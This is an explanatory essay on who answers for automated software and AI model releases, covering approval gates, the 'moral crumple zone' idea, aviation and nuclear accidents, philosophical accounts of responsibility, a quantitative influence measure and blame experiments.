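# Accountability of human approvers and the moral crumple zone in automated releases

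## What release sign-off is and what it means to answer for a release

A release sign-off is a recorded approval by an identified person, the approver, that lets new software or a newly trained AI model go out to users. A release pipeline is the series of steps that takes a change from development to users. It builds, tests and installs the software with little human help. The pipeline has gates, points that a release may pass only if a test succeeds or a person approves.

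An approver who has no real means of judging a release may still take the blame if it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish named this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash.

### From a finished change to its users

Suppose an online shop changes how it calculates discounts. A developer finishes the code and adds it to the shared repository. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, recommends automating nearly everything from there, including building, testing and deploying the program. The tests cover the cases somebody thought of, such as one discount code, two codes, or an expired one. In this example, they all pass.

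The pipeline stops at the approval gate. In CodePipeline, the pipeline tool of Amazon Web Services (AWS), someone with the right permission must then approve or reject the release, and the approval fails if nobody responds within seven days, according to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, but only one approval is needed. That leaves room for diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the task. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* also describes an optional setting that stops people from approving releases they started themselves. Administrators can bypass the gate unless the team changes another setting.

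A trained model goes through similar steps, but much of the testing is evaluation, in which the team runs the model on a set of examples and scores the answers. In SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, a team can register a new model version as pending. With the ready-made project templates, changing the version's status to "Approved" starts the deployment, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. A team can also automate the approval decision by setting a condition.

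Three groups take part in release decisions for OpenAI's most capable models. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group reviews two written reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board committee can hold back a major release while safety concerns remain. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

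After approval, a careful team first sends a small share of traffic to the new version, the "canary", and compares its results with those of the old version. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but only 5% of traffic reaches it, 1% of all requests fail, and the team can go back to the old version. Kayenta, a tool from Google and Netflix, runs statistical tests on the canary's measurements and combines them into one score. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, the tool then promotes the release, fails it, or calls for human approval, depending on limits that the team sets.

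An approver's place in this order affects what evidence they have to judge by. According to Google's guide, some defects appear only under real traffic, because tests do not cover every case and test systems differ from live ones. An approver who signs before the canary stage therefore lacks the best evidence. At the end of Kayenta's human path, the approver gets the releases whose scores were inconclusive.

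### What the approver sees

The approver may be given very little information about a release. In CodePipeline, the team can attach a web link and comments for the approver, but doesn't have to. AWS describes a review window with one tab for this material and another for the source revisions, which are the versions of the code that went into the release. In GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the approver selects the destination, optionally writes a comment, and clicks "Approve and deploy". Documentation of this kind shows the minimum a team must provide. Many teams surely supply more, such as a written summary, a dashboard or a list of passed tests, but these usually come from the same pipeline whose work the approver has to judge.

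To judge the discount release independently, the approver would need to know what the change does, which combinations of discounts the tests leave out, how the test system differs from the live shop, and how fast the shop could undo the release. A row of green ticks doesn't show any of this. The approver would also need to know how the team set the pass marks, since a loose definition of acceptable behaviour lets bad releases through. For a trained model, the approver would need to know how closely the evaluation examples resemble what users will ask.

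*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three general requirements for monitoring an AI system: the relevant signs of trouble must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Specialists from several disciplines drew up this framework, and no experiment supports it as a whole. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could judge a release without all three.

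Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to overlook problems it fails to flag, instead of checking other information. The term applies only when other information is available, so an approver who has only the pipeline's own summary is not showing automation bias by relying on it.

Some programmers now choose not to read the code. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, a well-known writer on programming, announced that he read none of the code his AI agents wrote and relied on many tests and other checks, though he has since retracted some of this. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, is less shocked than one might expect, because reading the code never caught every bug either. That seems right, and it makes "the approver should have read everything" a weaker complaint than it sounds, since a thorough reader would also have signed some bad releases.

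### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the approver signs, and over a weekend the discount release overcharges 3,000 customers. People will say that the approver is responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings, and the approver can be responsible in one sense but not in others. The usual way of distinguishing these senses goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI systems.

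Causal responsibility has the weakest requirements. For Porter and colleagues, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The release could not pass the gate without a signature, so the approver's sign-off qualifies, even if five other reviewers would have signed off too. The developer's mistake also qualifies, as does the failure to write the test that would have caught it.

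Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. An approver's duty might be to check the list of affected prices against last week's, or just to "approve releases", with no instructions on how. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A company violates the last condition if it also makes the approver answer for the delivery date. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists more ordinary failures, in which nobody has the duty, two people have it, or nobody told the person who has it.

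*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be rewards. For the approver, the forum could be an incident review, a manager or a regulator. Openness alone is not enough under this definition, so an approver whose signature is in a log that nobody reads is traceable but not accountable.

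A person can have to answer for something without being to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a philosophical paper on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who damages a parked car. The owner can demand an explanation immediately but should not yet blame the driver, who may have swerved to avoid a child. Having to answer creates a presumption of blame, which a good answer defeats. An approver who signed off on a release cannot answer that somebody else let it through, but can still argue that it contained an urgent security fix and was worth the risk, or that nothing on the screen showed the defect.

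Blame is the judgement that the approver was at fault for the overcharging. On Porter and colleagues' account it is fair only if the approver helped cause the harm, had enough control and knowledge, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. (They call this "moral accountability", which is easy to confuse with Bovens's relationship.)

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it, and it does not always fall on whoever is to blame. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, an overcharged customer would have to show that the approver owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was of a kind the duty covered. If the customer could not show one of these, an approver who was to blame might still not be liable. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's wrong even if it was not at fault itself.

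Seemann imagines a defendant who protests that a language model wrote the bug. The judge replies, "you signed off on the release, didn't you?" and passes sentence. The scene is invented and is not evidence of what courts do, but it reflects a real worry that courts may assign responsibility with little regard for how people actually produce software. The signature shows who approved the release, but a criminal conviction normally also requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, which the scene leaves out.

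### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had adequate control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.

For an approver, control means the power to refuse and the time to use it. A "Reject" button is not enough if an administrator will push the release through anyway, or if forty approvals are due by noon. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how losing a real choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and chose an action in each. A simulated AI system left them six, four, two or one of the six listed actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with a single action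 felt less responsible than all the others, and also felt that they had known less and caused less. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but that would not have saved the drone, and participants did it in under 2% of decisions.

The participants were lay people in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not whether they deserved blame. But it suggests that two options are enough for people to feel responsible, as long as both are real. An approver whose refusal would be overridden by an administrator is closer to the participants who had only one action.

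Knowledge requires information and the competence to understand it. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. If John's ignorance was innocent, he seems blameless. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say his ignorance doesn't excuse him, or at least not fully. An approver who never opened the link to the test report is like John if he had thrown away the booklet. An approver who received no link has a better excuse, though we might ask why they signed without requesting one.

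Philosophers disagree on two points that matter in practice here. The first is how specific the person's foresight must be. Some hold that John must have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, others that he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. Anyone who signs releases for a living knows that some of them will fail. If that general belief were enough, approvers would always meet this part of the condition, and it would protect nobody. So a fair test probably has to depend on what the approver could reasonably have foreseen about the particular release.

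The other dispute is about careless ignorance. On one strict view, people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knew they were doing wrong when they failed to inform themselves. An approver who sincerely believed the green ticks were enough would then not be to blame. Critics reply that this excuses too many people who seem plainly at fault, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. They add that if blame required conscious thought about the wrong, people could avoid blame by not thinking about it. The critics' view is more convincing for a job that consists of checking.

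### A thousand releases

In a hypothetical example, 20 of the 1,000 releases that reach the gate are seriously defective. The approver stops 30% of the defective releases and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

Without the approver, 2% of releases would be defective. With the approver, 14 of the 945 approved releases are defective, or about 1.5%. The check keeps six serious failures away from users, but it also holds up 49 sound releases. Roughly nine refusals in ten are therefore mistakes, and colleagues will mostly know the approver as someone who delays good work.

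A stricter approver would stop more bad releases, but also more good ones. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of picking out real warnings from noise, and signal detection theory can be used to make a rough estimate of the effect. Assume that the warning signs in good and bad releases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the approver becomes strict enough to stop 60% of the bad releases, without getting any better at telling them from good ones, the share of good releases stopped rises from 5% to about 19%. The approver then stops 12 bad releases and some 190 good ones, and still signs off on the other eight bad releases.

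In the original case, the approver's name is on all 14 failures. The figures don't show how many were the approver's fault, which depends on whether there were visible signs of trouble and whether the approver had the time and power to act on them. They also don't show whether having a named approver made a difference, since an anonymous reviewer with the same screen and skill would also have stopped six. If having to sign makes the approver look harder, and the share of bad releases caught rises from 30% to 50%, four more failures are kept from users. If the share stays at 30%, the signature changes only who is blamed for the 14.

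## The theory of how blame reaches a person with little control

The idea of the moral crumple zone comes from research on aircraft and nuclear power. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible, even if that operator had little control over what the system did. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation for working while the operator takes the blame, even if nobody intends this.

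### Autopilots in court

The argument grew out of a history of autopilots and the lawsuits over them. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) notes that by the 1940s newspapers were describing autopilots as replacements for the pilot. In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read books. Yet as autopilots took over more of the flying, courts mostly did not hold their designers responsible for more of the crashes.

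In Klein v. United States (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court held that the pilot's decision not to switch on the autopilot caused the crash, because the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence. In Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta (1962), the plaintiff argued that an airliner's crew had switched off the autopilot without noticing, because the switch had no guard. The autopilot's manufacturer won because its manual warned that this could happen, and the court treated the warning as a guard of sorts. An approver whose screen links to a long test report is in a similar position, because somebody can say afterwards that the warning was there.

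Under the US federal rule behind these cases, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. The rules for certifying autopilots accommodate this by requiring that the pilot have three seconds to correct a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second during manoeuvres and landing approaches. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those numbers. They called the operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs liability for actions that many people and machines shared.

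The record is more mixed than their title suggests. Manufacturers did lose when there was good evidence of a defect, though a crash usually destroys that evidence. Airlines were the typical defendants in the early cases. In Nelson v. American Airlines (1968), where a faulty autopilot injured a passenger, the appeal court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. So the employer often paid while the accident was blamed on "pilot error". Similarly, a software company could easily refund its customers while its incident report names the approver.

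### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the second reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor, which had been in commercial operation for three months, shut down automatically, and backup pumps started. But somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve had also opened to release pressure, as it should, but had jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

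According to Elish, the control room had no direct reading of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. With alarms sounding and lights flashing, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to what was left out of the story. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but the managers had kept the reactor running and told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story mentioned only near the end that the plant's design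 made it especially hard to control.

The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found systemic problems, and one of its main recommendations was to pay more attention to how people and control systems work together. But it also wrote in the opening pages of its report that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. That claim holds only if a control panel that misleads its operators counts as good equipment. Elish is at her most persuasive here, because the commission knew the facts about the panel and still attributed the failure to people.

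### Air France Flight 447

Thirty years later, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reported in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes at 2:10:05 on 1 June 2009. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed, rejecting the bad data and switching to a mode with fewer protections.

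In the new mode, the computer no longer overrode inputs that would make the aircraft stall, as it does in the normal mode. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The two copilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they steer. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to stall. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to push the nose down.

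The cockpit made the stall hard to recognize. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots had no display of the angle at which the wings met the air, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control sticks, so at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The captain, who had been resting, came back after about a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

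The investigators' summary lists six events that led to the crash. One is the inconsistent speed readings, and the other five concern what the crew did or failed to do. The investigators also wrote that they do not apportion blame, and their 41 recommendations covered certification, training, cockpit design and the oversight of airlines. Press coverage followed the list's emphasis on the crew. As Elish describes it, a typical CNN story led with the crew's confusion. Readers learned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes, though not yet on this aircraft. The regulator had not made the replacement mandatory.

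Elish argues that certification completes the shift of blame to the pilots. An autopilot counts as working if it hands over control in the specified way, and this one did. No certificate covers how the autopilot and a startled crew interact. Because nothing in the machine had malfunctioned by the official definition, the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and held them solely culpable, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The presiding judge on appeal objected that this ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as quoted in Dawn's *Air France, Airbus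 convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. The companies, which had blamed pilot error, said they would appeal to France's highest court.

The ruling shows that a person in a moral crumple zone need not carry the blame permanently. It doesn't refute Elish, who wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. Still, it took almost seventeen years for a court to move the blame, and the fine was €225,000 for each company. The pilots were dead and could not be tried, whereas a named approver is alive and easy to find immediately after a failure.

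### Why the Therac-25's maker was blamed

Blame does sometimes reach the manufacturer. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed that it had not, so the technician reasonably tried again. Investigators traced the fault to the software, the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and the New York Times put "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

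Elish draws three conditions from the contrast, the first of which is publicity. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time newspapers reported them, the fault had already been assigned to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

Blame also depended on what the operator could see. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients said they felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it. The Air France pilots had enough information, in theory, to save the aircraft, but their training and their cockpit made it hard to use. If this pattern is general, a little information is worse for the operator than none, because it lets people say afterwards that the operator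 should have known.

Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as its makers had designed it to. On Elish's reading, the automated systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 did work as designed, but the design was poor. A product is much easier to blame when it malfunctions than when it meets a bad specification.

These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The Therac-25 case differs from the other two in all three respects, so it can't show which difference mattered. Elish also chose the accidents to illustrate an idea, so they show that operators can be blamed in this way, but not how often they are.

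### More than a scapegoat

Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating, because it can form without a manager picking out a junior employee to blame. It can arise from a rule written decades earlier that makes the pilot the final authority, a certificate that covers the software but not the handover, or a panel that shows one tank but hides another. After an accident, honest investigators who follow the rules and definitions they have been given will blame the operator.

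This changes what would count as a remedy. Replacing a vindictive manager would protect people from scapegoating, but it would leave the rule, the certificate and the panel unchanged. MIT Technology Review quotes Elish as wanting regulators to look at whole systems of people and machines. She proposes that they ask whether the human's role is reasonable, a question she also raised about the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash.

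One of her examples resembles release approval. In 2015 Tesla proposed that before a car changed lanes by itself, the driver would have to "sign off" by using the turn signal. The driver would contribute very little to each lane change but would have approved it.

### From the cockpit to the approval screen

Much of this carries over to an approver. The pipeline determines what the approver can see, as the control panel did at Three Mile Island. If every test passed, the pipeline performed as designed, even if nobody wrote a test that would have caught the problem. Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over, and an approver who hasn't read code for two years will probably be worse at spotting a suspicious change. A company rule that gives the approver the final say has the same effect as the rule about the pilot in command.

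The copilots had about four minutes, with alarms going off, and doing nothing would not have saved them. An approver faces no such emergency and can usually refuse a release at no risk to anyone and ask for another test, so approvers deserve somewhat less sympathy than the pilots. The approver also judges before anything has gone wrong, when there is no alarm to misread. In that respect an approver resembles the Therac-25 technician, who escaped blame. Unlike an approver, though, the technician had not signed a statement that the machine was fit to use.

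How much the extra time helps depends on how the company runs the gate. A reviewer who had to decide on 300 proposals in an eight-hour day without breaks would have 96 seconds for each, less time per decision than the copilots had. The power to refuse would also be mostly theoretical, since refusing even a tenth of the proposals would mean 30 arguments a day.

According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people who answer for an organisation's results need both discretion and something to lose, but people in a moral crumple zone have only something to lose. An approver with a short queue, access to the evidence and refusals that are upheld meets this standard, but the reviewer who does 300 reviews a day does not.

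### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Two older ideas seem to point in the opposite direction. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. He wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, listing it with three other barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. She used the Therac-25 as an example. The blame reached its manufacturer, but so many programmers and executives had a part in it that it was hard to trace the blame to individuals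 within the company.

When several people approve a release, each person's causal responsibility depends on how many approvals the release needed. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier model that gives a person a causal responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action decisive. Suppose five people approve a bad release that needed only one approval. Four of them would have to withdraw before the fifth person's approval became decisive, so each gets 1/5. If the release had needed all five approvals, each person could have stopped it alone, so each gets 1. The total can then be five because blame for a harm is not a fixed amount to be divided.

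The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns and changes after it leaves the factory, nobody has enough control over what it does to be fairly held responsible for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided this into four gaps: nobody may be culpable, nobody may be able to explain the outcome to the people it harmed, nobody may be able to explain it to the public, and the people involved may not see that they had a duty to prevent it. Other philosophers deny that there is any gap.

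The theories of many hands and the responsibility gap hold that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for an accident. Elish's claim that the wrong person is blamed can be true of the same accident, because it is about who gets the blame rather than who deserves it. She presents the crumple zone as a result of such gaps. People want somebody to answer for a disaster, so if no one clearly deserves the blame, it goes to whoever was closest.

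A named signature affects the four gaps differently. It gives customers and the public somebody to question, and it may remind the approver of a duty they would otherwise have overlooked. But it can't make the approver culpable. If nobody understood the new model well enough to foresee the failure, a signature doesn't change that, and Elish objects to treating it as though it did.

One proposed solution is meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the requirement that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A company could choose approvers who meet this standard, but many seem to choose them by job title.

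### The case for a name

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is the best-known advocate of individual responsibility in engineering. He held that responsibility can only belong to a person, and that someone who shares or delegates it still has all of it. He also argued that if nobody can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, then nobody was ever really responsible.

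A strong argument against release committees is that each member can assume another has read the test report. If all six members of a committee assume this, nobody reads the report, and afterwards they can all say truthfully that they had no reason to worry, which a single named approver can't say.

Blame can also deter carelessness. An approver who expects to answer for a release has a reason to open the report and will ask developers for better tests before signing. If forty developers need that signature, one worried approver can raise the standard for all of them. Deterrence can work even if the approver is not the person most at fault when a release goes wrong, as long as they are well placed to prevent the failure.

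Naming an approver also gives that person the standing to refuse. Colleagues can ignore a developer who has doubts about a release, but not an approver whose signature the pipeline requires. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes an extreme version of this. The pipeline would block any AI model without cryptographic signatures from the lead AI safety engineer, an oversight board and the chief compliance officer, all of whom would accept liability by signing. The model would also need to score at least 80 on an index and breach no safety red line. Rickover would probably have objected to the board's role, because a board is not one identifiable person.

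Finally, the approver had a choice. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that needs a person only to press a button at the start of each production cycle. If the factory builds the intended cars, it is reasonable to hold that person responsible for them, since nothing would have happened without the button press. In a second version, a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around it. Calderonio concedes that full responsibility may then be too much, because the person could neither foresee nor control the change, though he denies that the robots decided anything. The argument is therefore weakest when a release does something nobody expected, which is when an approver most needs an answer.

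Baum and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making a weaker claim. They hold that a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The approver of the faulty discount release would then owe the overcharged customers an account of the decision, however good the excuse. This seems to me the strongest version of the argument. But the person they describe also sets the agent's rules. In a release pipeline, that person may be whoever chose the tests and pass marks, someone the approver may never have met.

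### What fear of blame hides

Safety specialists have long objected to all this on the grounds that people who fear punishment stop talking. Suppose the discount release fails and the approver knows why it got through. The queue was long, the report took twenty minutes to load, and nobody had opened one since March. This would be very useful to the incident review, but an approver who expects to be dismissed for admitting it will say that the tests passed. The company then fixes the discount code and leaves the approval gate as it was. It also stops hearing about near misses, which nobody has to report.

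Aviation deals with this by separating the investigation of accidents from the assignment of liability. The French investigators of Flight 447 aimed only to improve safety and left liability to the courts. An approach called just culture also protects people who report honest mistakes, while still allowing punishment for recklessness. A common test for telling the two apart is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If any approver with the same queue would have signed, there is nothing to gain by replacing the one who did. Software companies such as Etsy and Google adopted a similar practice, the blameless review, in which engineers reconstruct what people knew at the time and look for ways to change the system.

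Another weakness of deterrence is that it affects only what the approver can change. A frightened approver with no better evidence can only become stricter or collect paperwork that protects only the approver. In the example of the thousand releases, becoming strict enough to stop twice as many bad releases meant stopping nearly four times as many good ones.

Rickover wanted to know who made the decision, and the people running a blameless review need to know that too, since they can hardly reconstruct what an unknown person saw. The two sides disagree about what should happen next. Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible, so a company can name its approvers, question them closely, punish almost none of them and still hold them accountable. Approvers may not believe a promise that punishment will be rare, particularly after a failure that gets into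 the newspapers.

### Putting it on the organisation

If the approver had little control, people naturally look for whoever had more. The company decides how many releases one person must approve, what the screen shows and how long the tests run, and it also earns the money. Elish and Hwang wanted accountability to extend to the designers and engineers who create the software and its controls.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, so that firms cannot avoid liability by citing an AI agent's autonomy. Responsibility would rest entirely with the people who configure how the agent operates. The paper uses "moral crumple zone" for blame that shifts to the agent, which is nearly the reverse of what Elish meant. Strict liability is attractive here because a company that pays for a failed release whatever the approver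 did gains nothing in court by having somebody to blame, and has a reason to spend money on the gate.

The objection is that organisations don't feel anything. A fine of €225,000 is trivial for an aircraft manufacturer, and once the company has paid, the problem of many hands recurs inside it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that, in public bodies, responsibility for every result must end with human beings. This is a good reason to name somebody, but not to name the approver rather than the executive who set the approver's workload. If the aim is to find a person with both discretion and something to lose, the executive will often be the better candidate.

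### Measuring the approver's influence

All these arguments depend on how much influence the approver really has, and Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure it. Call the machine's recommendation Y and the final decision Z. Their measure is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a yes-or-no decision in which "yes" has probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision for somebody who knows nothing about the case. H(Z|Y) is what remains once they know the machine's recommendation. The model attributes everything that remains to the human. (In the general version, Y also includes the data the machine collected and its analysis.)

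Suppose a pipeline recommends release 90% of the time. The approver overrides 2% of those recommendations and always follows a recommendation to stop. Out of 1,000 proposed releases, the pipeline recommends 900, the approver stops 18 of them, and 882 go out.

When the pipeline recommends stopping, the outcome is certain. When it recommends release, the approver has a 2% chance of refusing, which has an entropy of 0.141. The pipeline recommends release 90% of the time, so H(Z|Y) = 0.9 × 0.141 = 0.127. Overall, 88.2% of releases go out, so H(Z) = 0.524. The approver's score is 0.127/0.524, or about 0.24.

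| What the approver does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Stops 2% of recommended releases | 0.24 |
| Stops 10% of recommended releases | 0.60 |
| Ignores the pipeline and tosses a coin | 1 |

The last row shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it has no term for whether the approver was right. Somebody who stops 2% of recommended releases at random scores 0.24, the same as somebody who stops 18 dangerous ones, and refusing more releases at random raises the score. A score of 0 also does not prove that the approver was careless, because an approver who studied every report and agreed with an excellent pipeline each time would get 0. The score measures average influence over decisions and cannot be used to judge effort or fault in a particular case.

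Douer and Meyer also calculated the expected score for an ideally rational person, using the example of a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to an operator who has some independent information. The operator's score fell below 0.2 when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to 0 when the machine was more than three times as good. The operator could override the machine at any time but, being rational, rarely did. As automated tests improve, the scores of approvers who add no information of their own should fall in the same way, regardless of the company's policy on human control.

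The score rose again when the operator and the machine's designers weighed mistakes differently. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the score went from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 once the operator's and designers' thresholds for acting differed by a factor of more than ten. An approver who signs off by name and will personally take the blame for a failure may fear it much more than the people who set the pass marks did, and therefore overrule the pipeline more often. This would increase the approver's influence without improving their judgement.

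People's behaviour seems to follow the model to some extent. In the experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants contributed more and felt more responsible when their responsibility under the model was higher.

A company could calculate the score from its own release log, which should contain both the recommendations and the decisions. It would have to treat the result with caution, because the model assumes a stable system, but pipelines change all the time. It would also need to look up what was wrong with the 18 releases the approver stopped.

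## Experiments on whom people blame

Customers who hear that a release failed will judge its approver without knowing that the approver may have had almost no influence on it. Elish used accidents and press coverage to work out how people make such judgements. Psychologists have tested this with experiments, most of which use vignettes, short invented stories about a harm. The researchers change a detail between versions of a story, such as whether a driver was paying attention, and randomly assign each participant one version. Participants rate how responsible each party is, usually from 0 to 100. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail made the difference.

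These experiments can isolate the effect of a single detail, which no real accident can do. But participants lose nothing by blaming the wrong person, and they know only what the story tells them. Their judgments are therefore a poor guide to whom an incident review would blame, though quite a good guide to whom people reading the news would blame.

The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. In Minjoo Joo's experiments, published in 2024 as *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants read about AI systems that did something immoral, such as showing violent videos to children. They blamed an AI more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide the blame between the parties rather than rate each one separately.

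### A driver who could not react in time

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver was less able to prevent the crash. They recruited 250 licence holders online and dropped 12 who failed attention checks. Everyone read about Robyn, whose partially automated car had driven itself for a long time without trouble. The car then encountered a situation it couldn't handle and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

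Each of the five versions went to about fifty participants. Robyn was either watching the road, looking for a podcast for a few seconds, wondering about dinner for a few seconds, reading news articles for a few minutes, or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and whether Robyn could have taken control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were.

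Participants understood the problem. They rated a distracted Robyn as much less aware of the situation, and a less aware Robyn as less able to take control. But this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed Robyn. If anything, distraction made it worse. The model's estimate is about 10 points more blame, though the 99% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to over 21. It made no significant difference whether the distraction was short or long, or whether Robyn had chosen it. (As printed, the daydream that was meant to be long also lasts "a few seconds", so the test of duration may be weaker than it looks.)

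The car's blame rating was about 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Neither got more of the blame when Robyn was less able to act.

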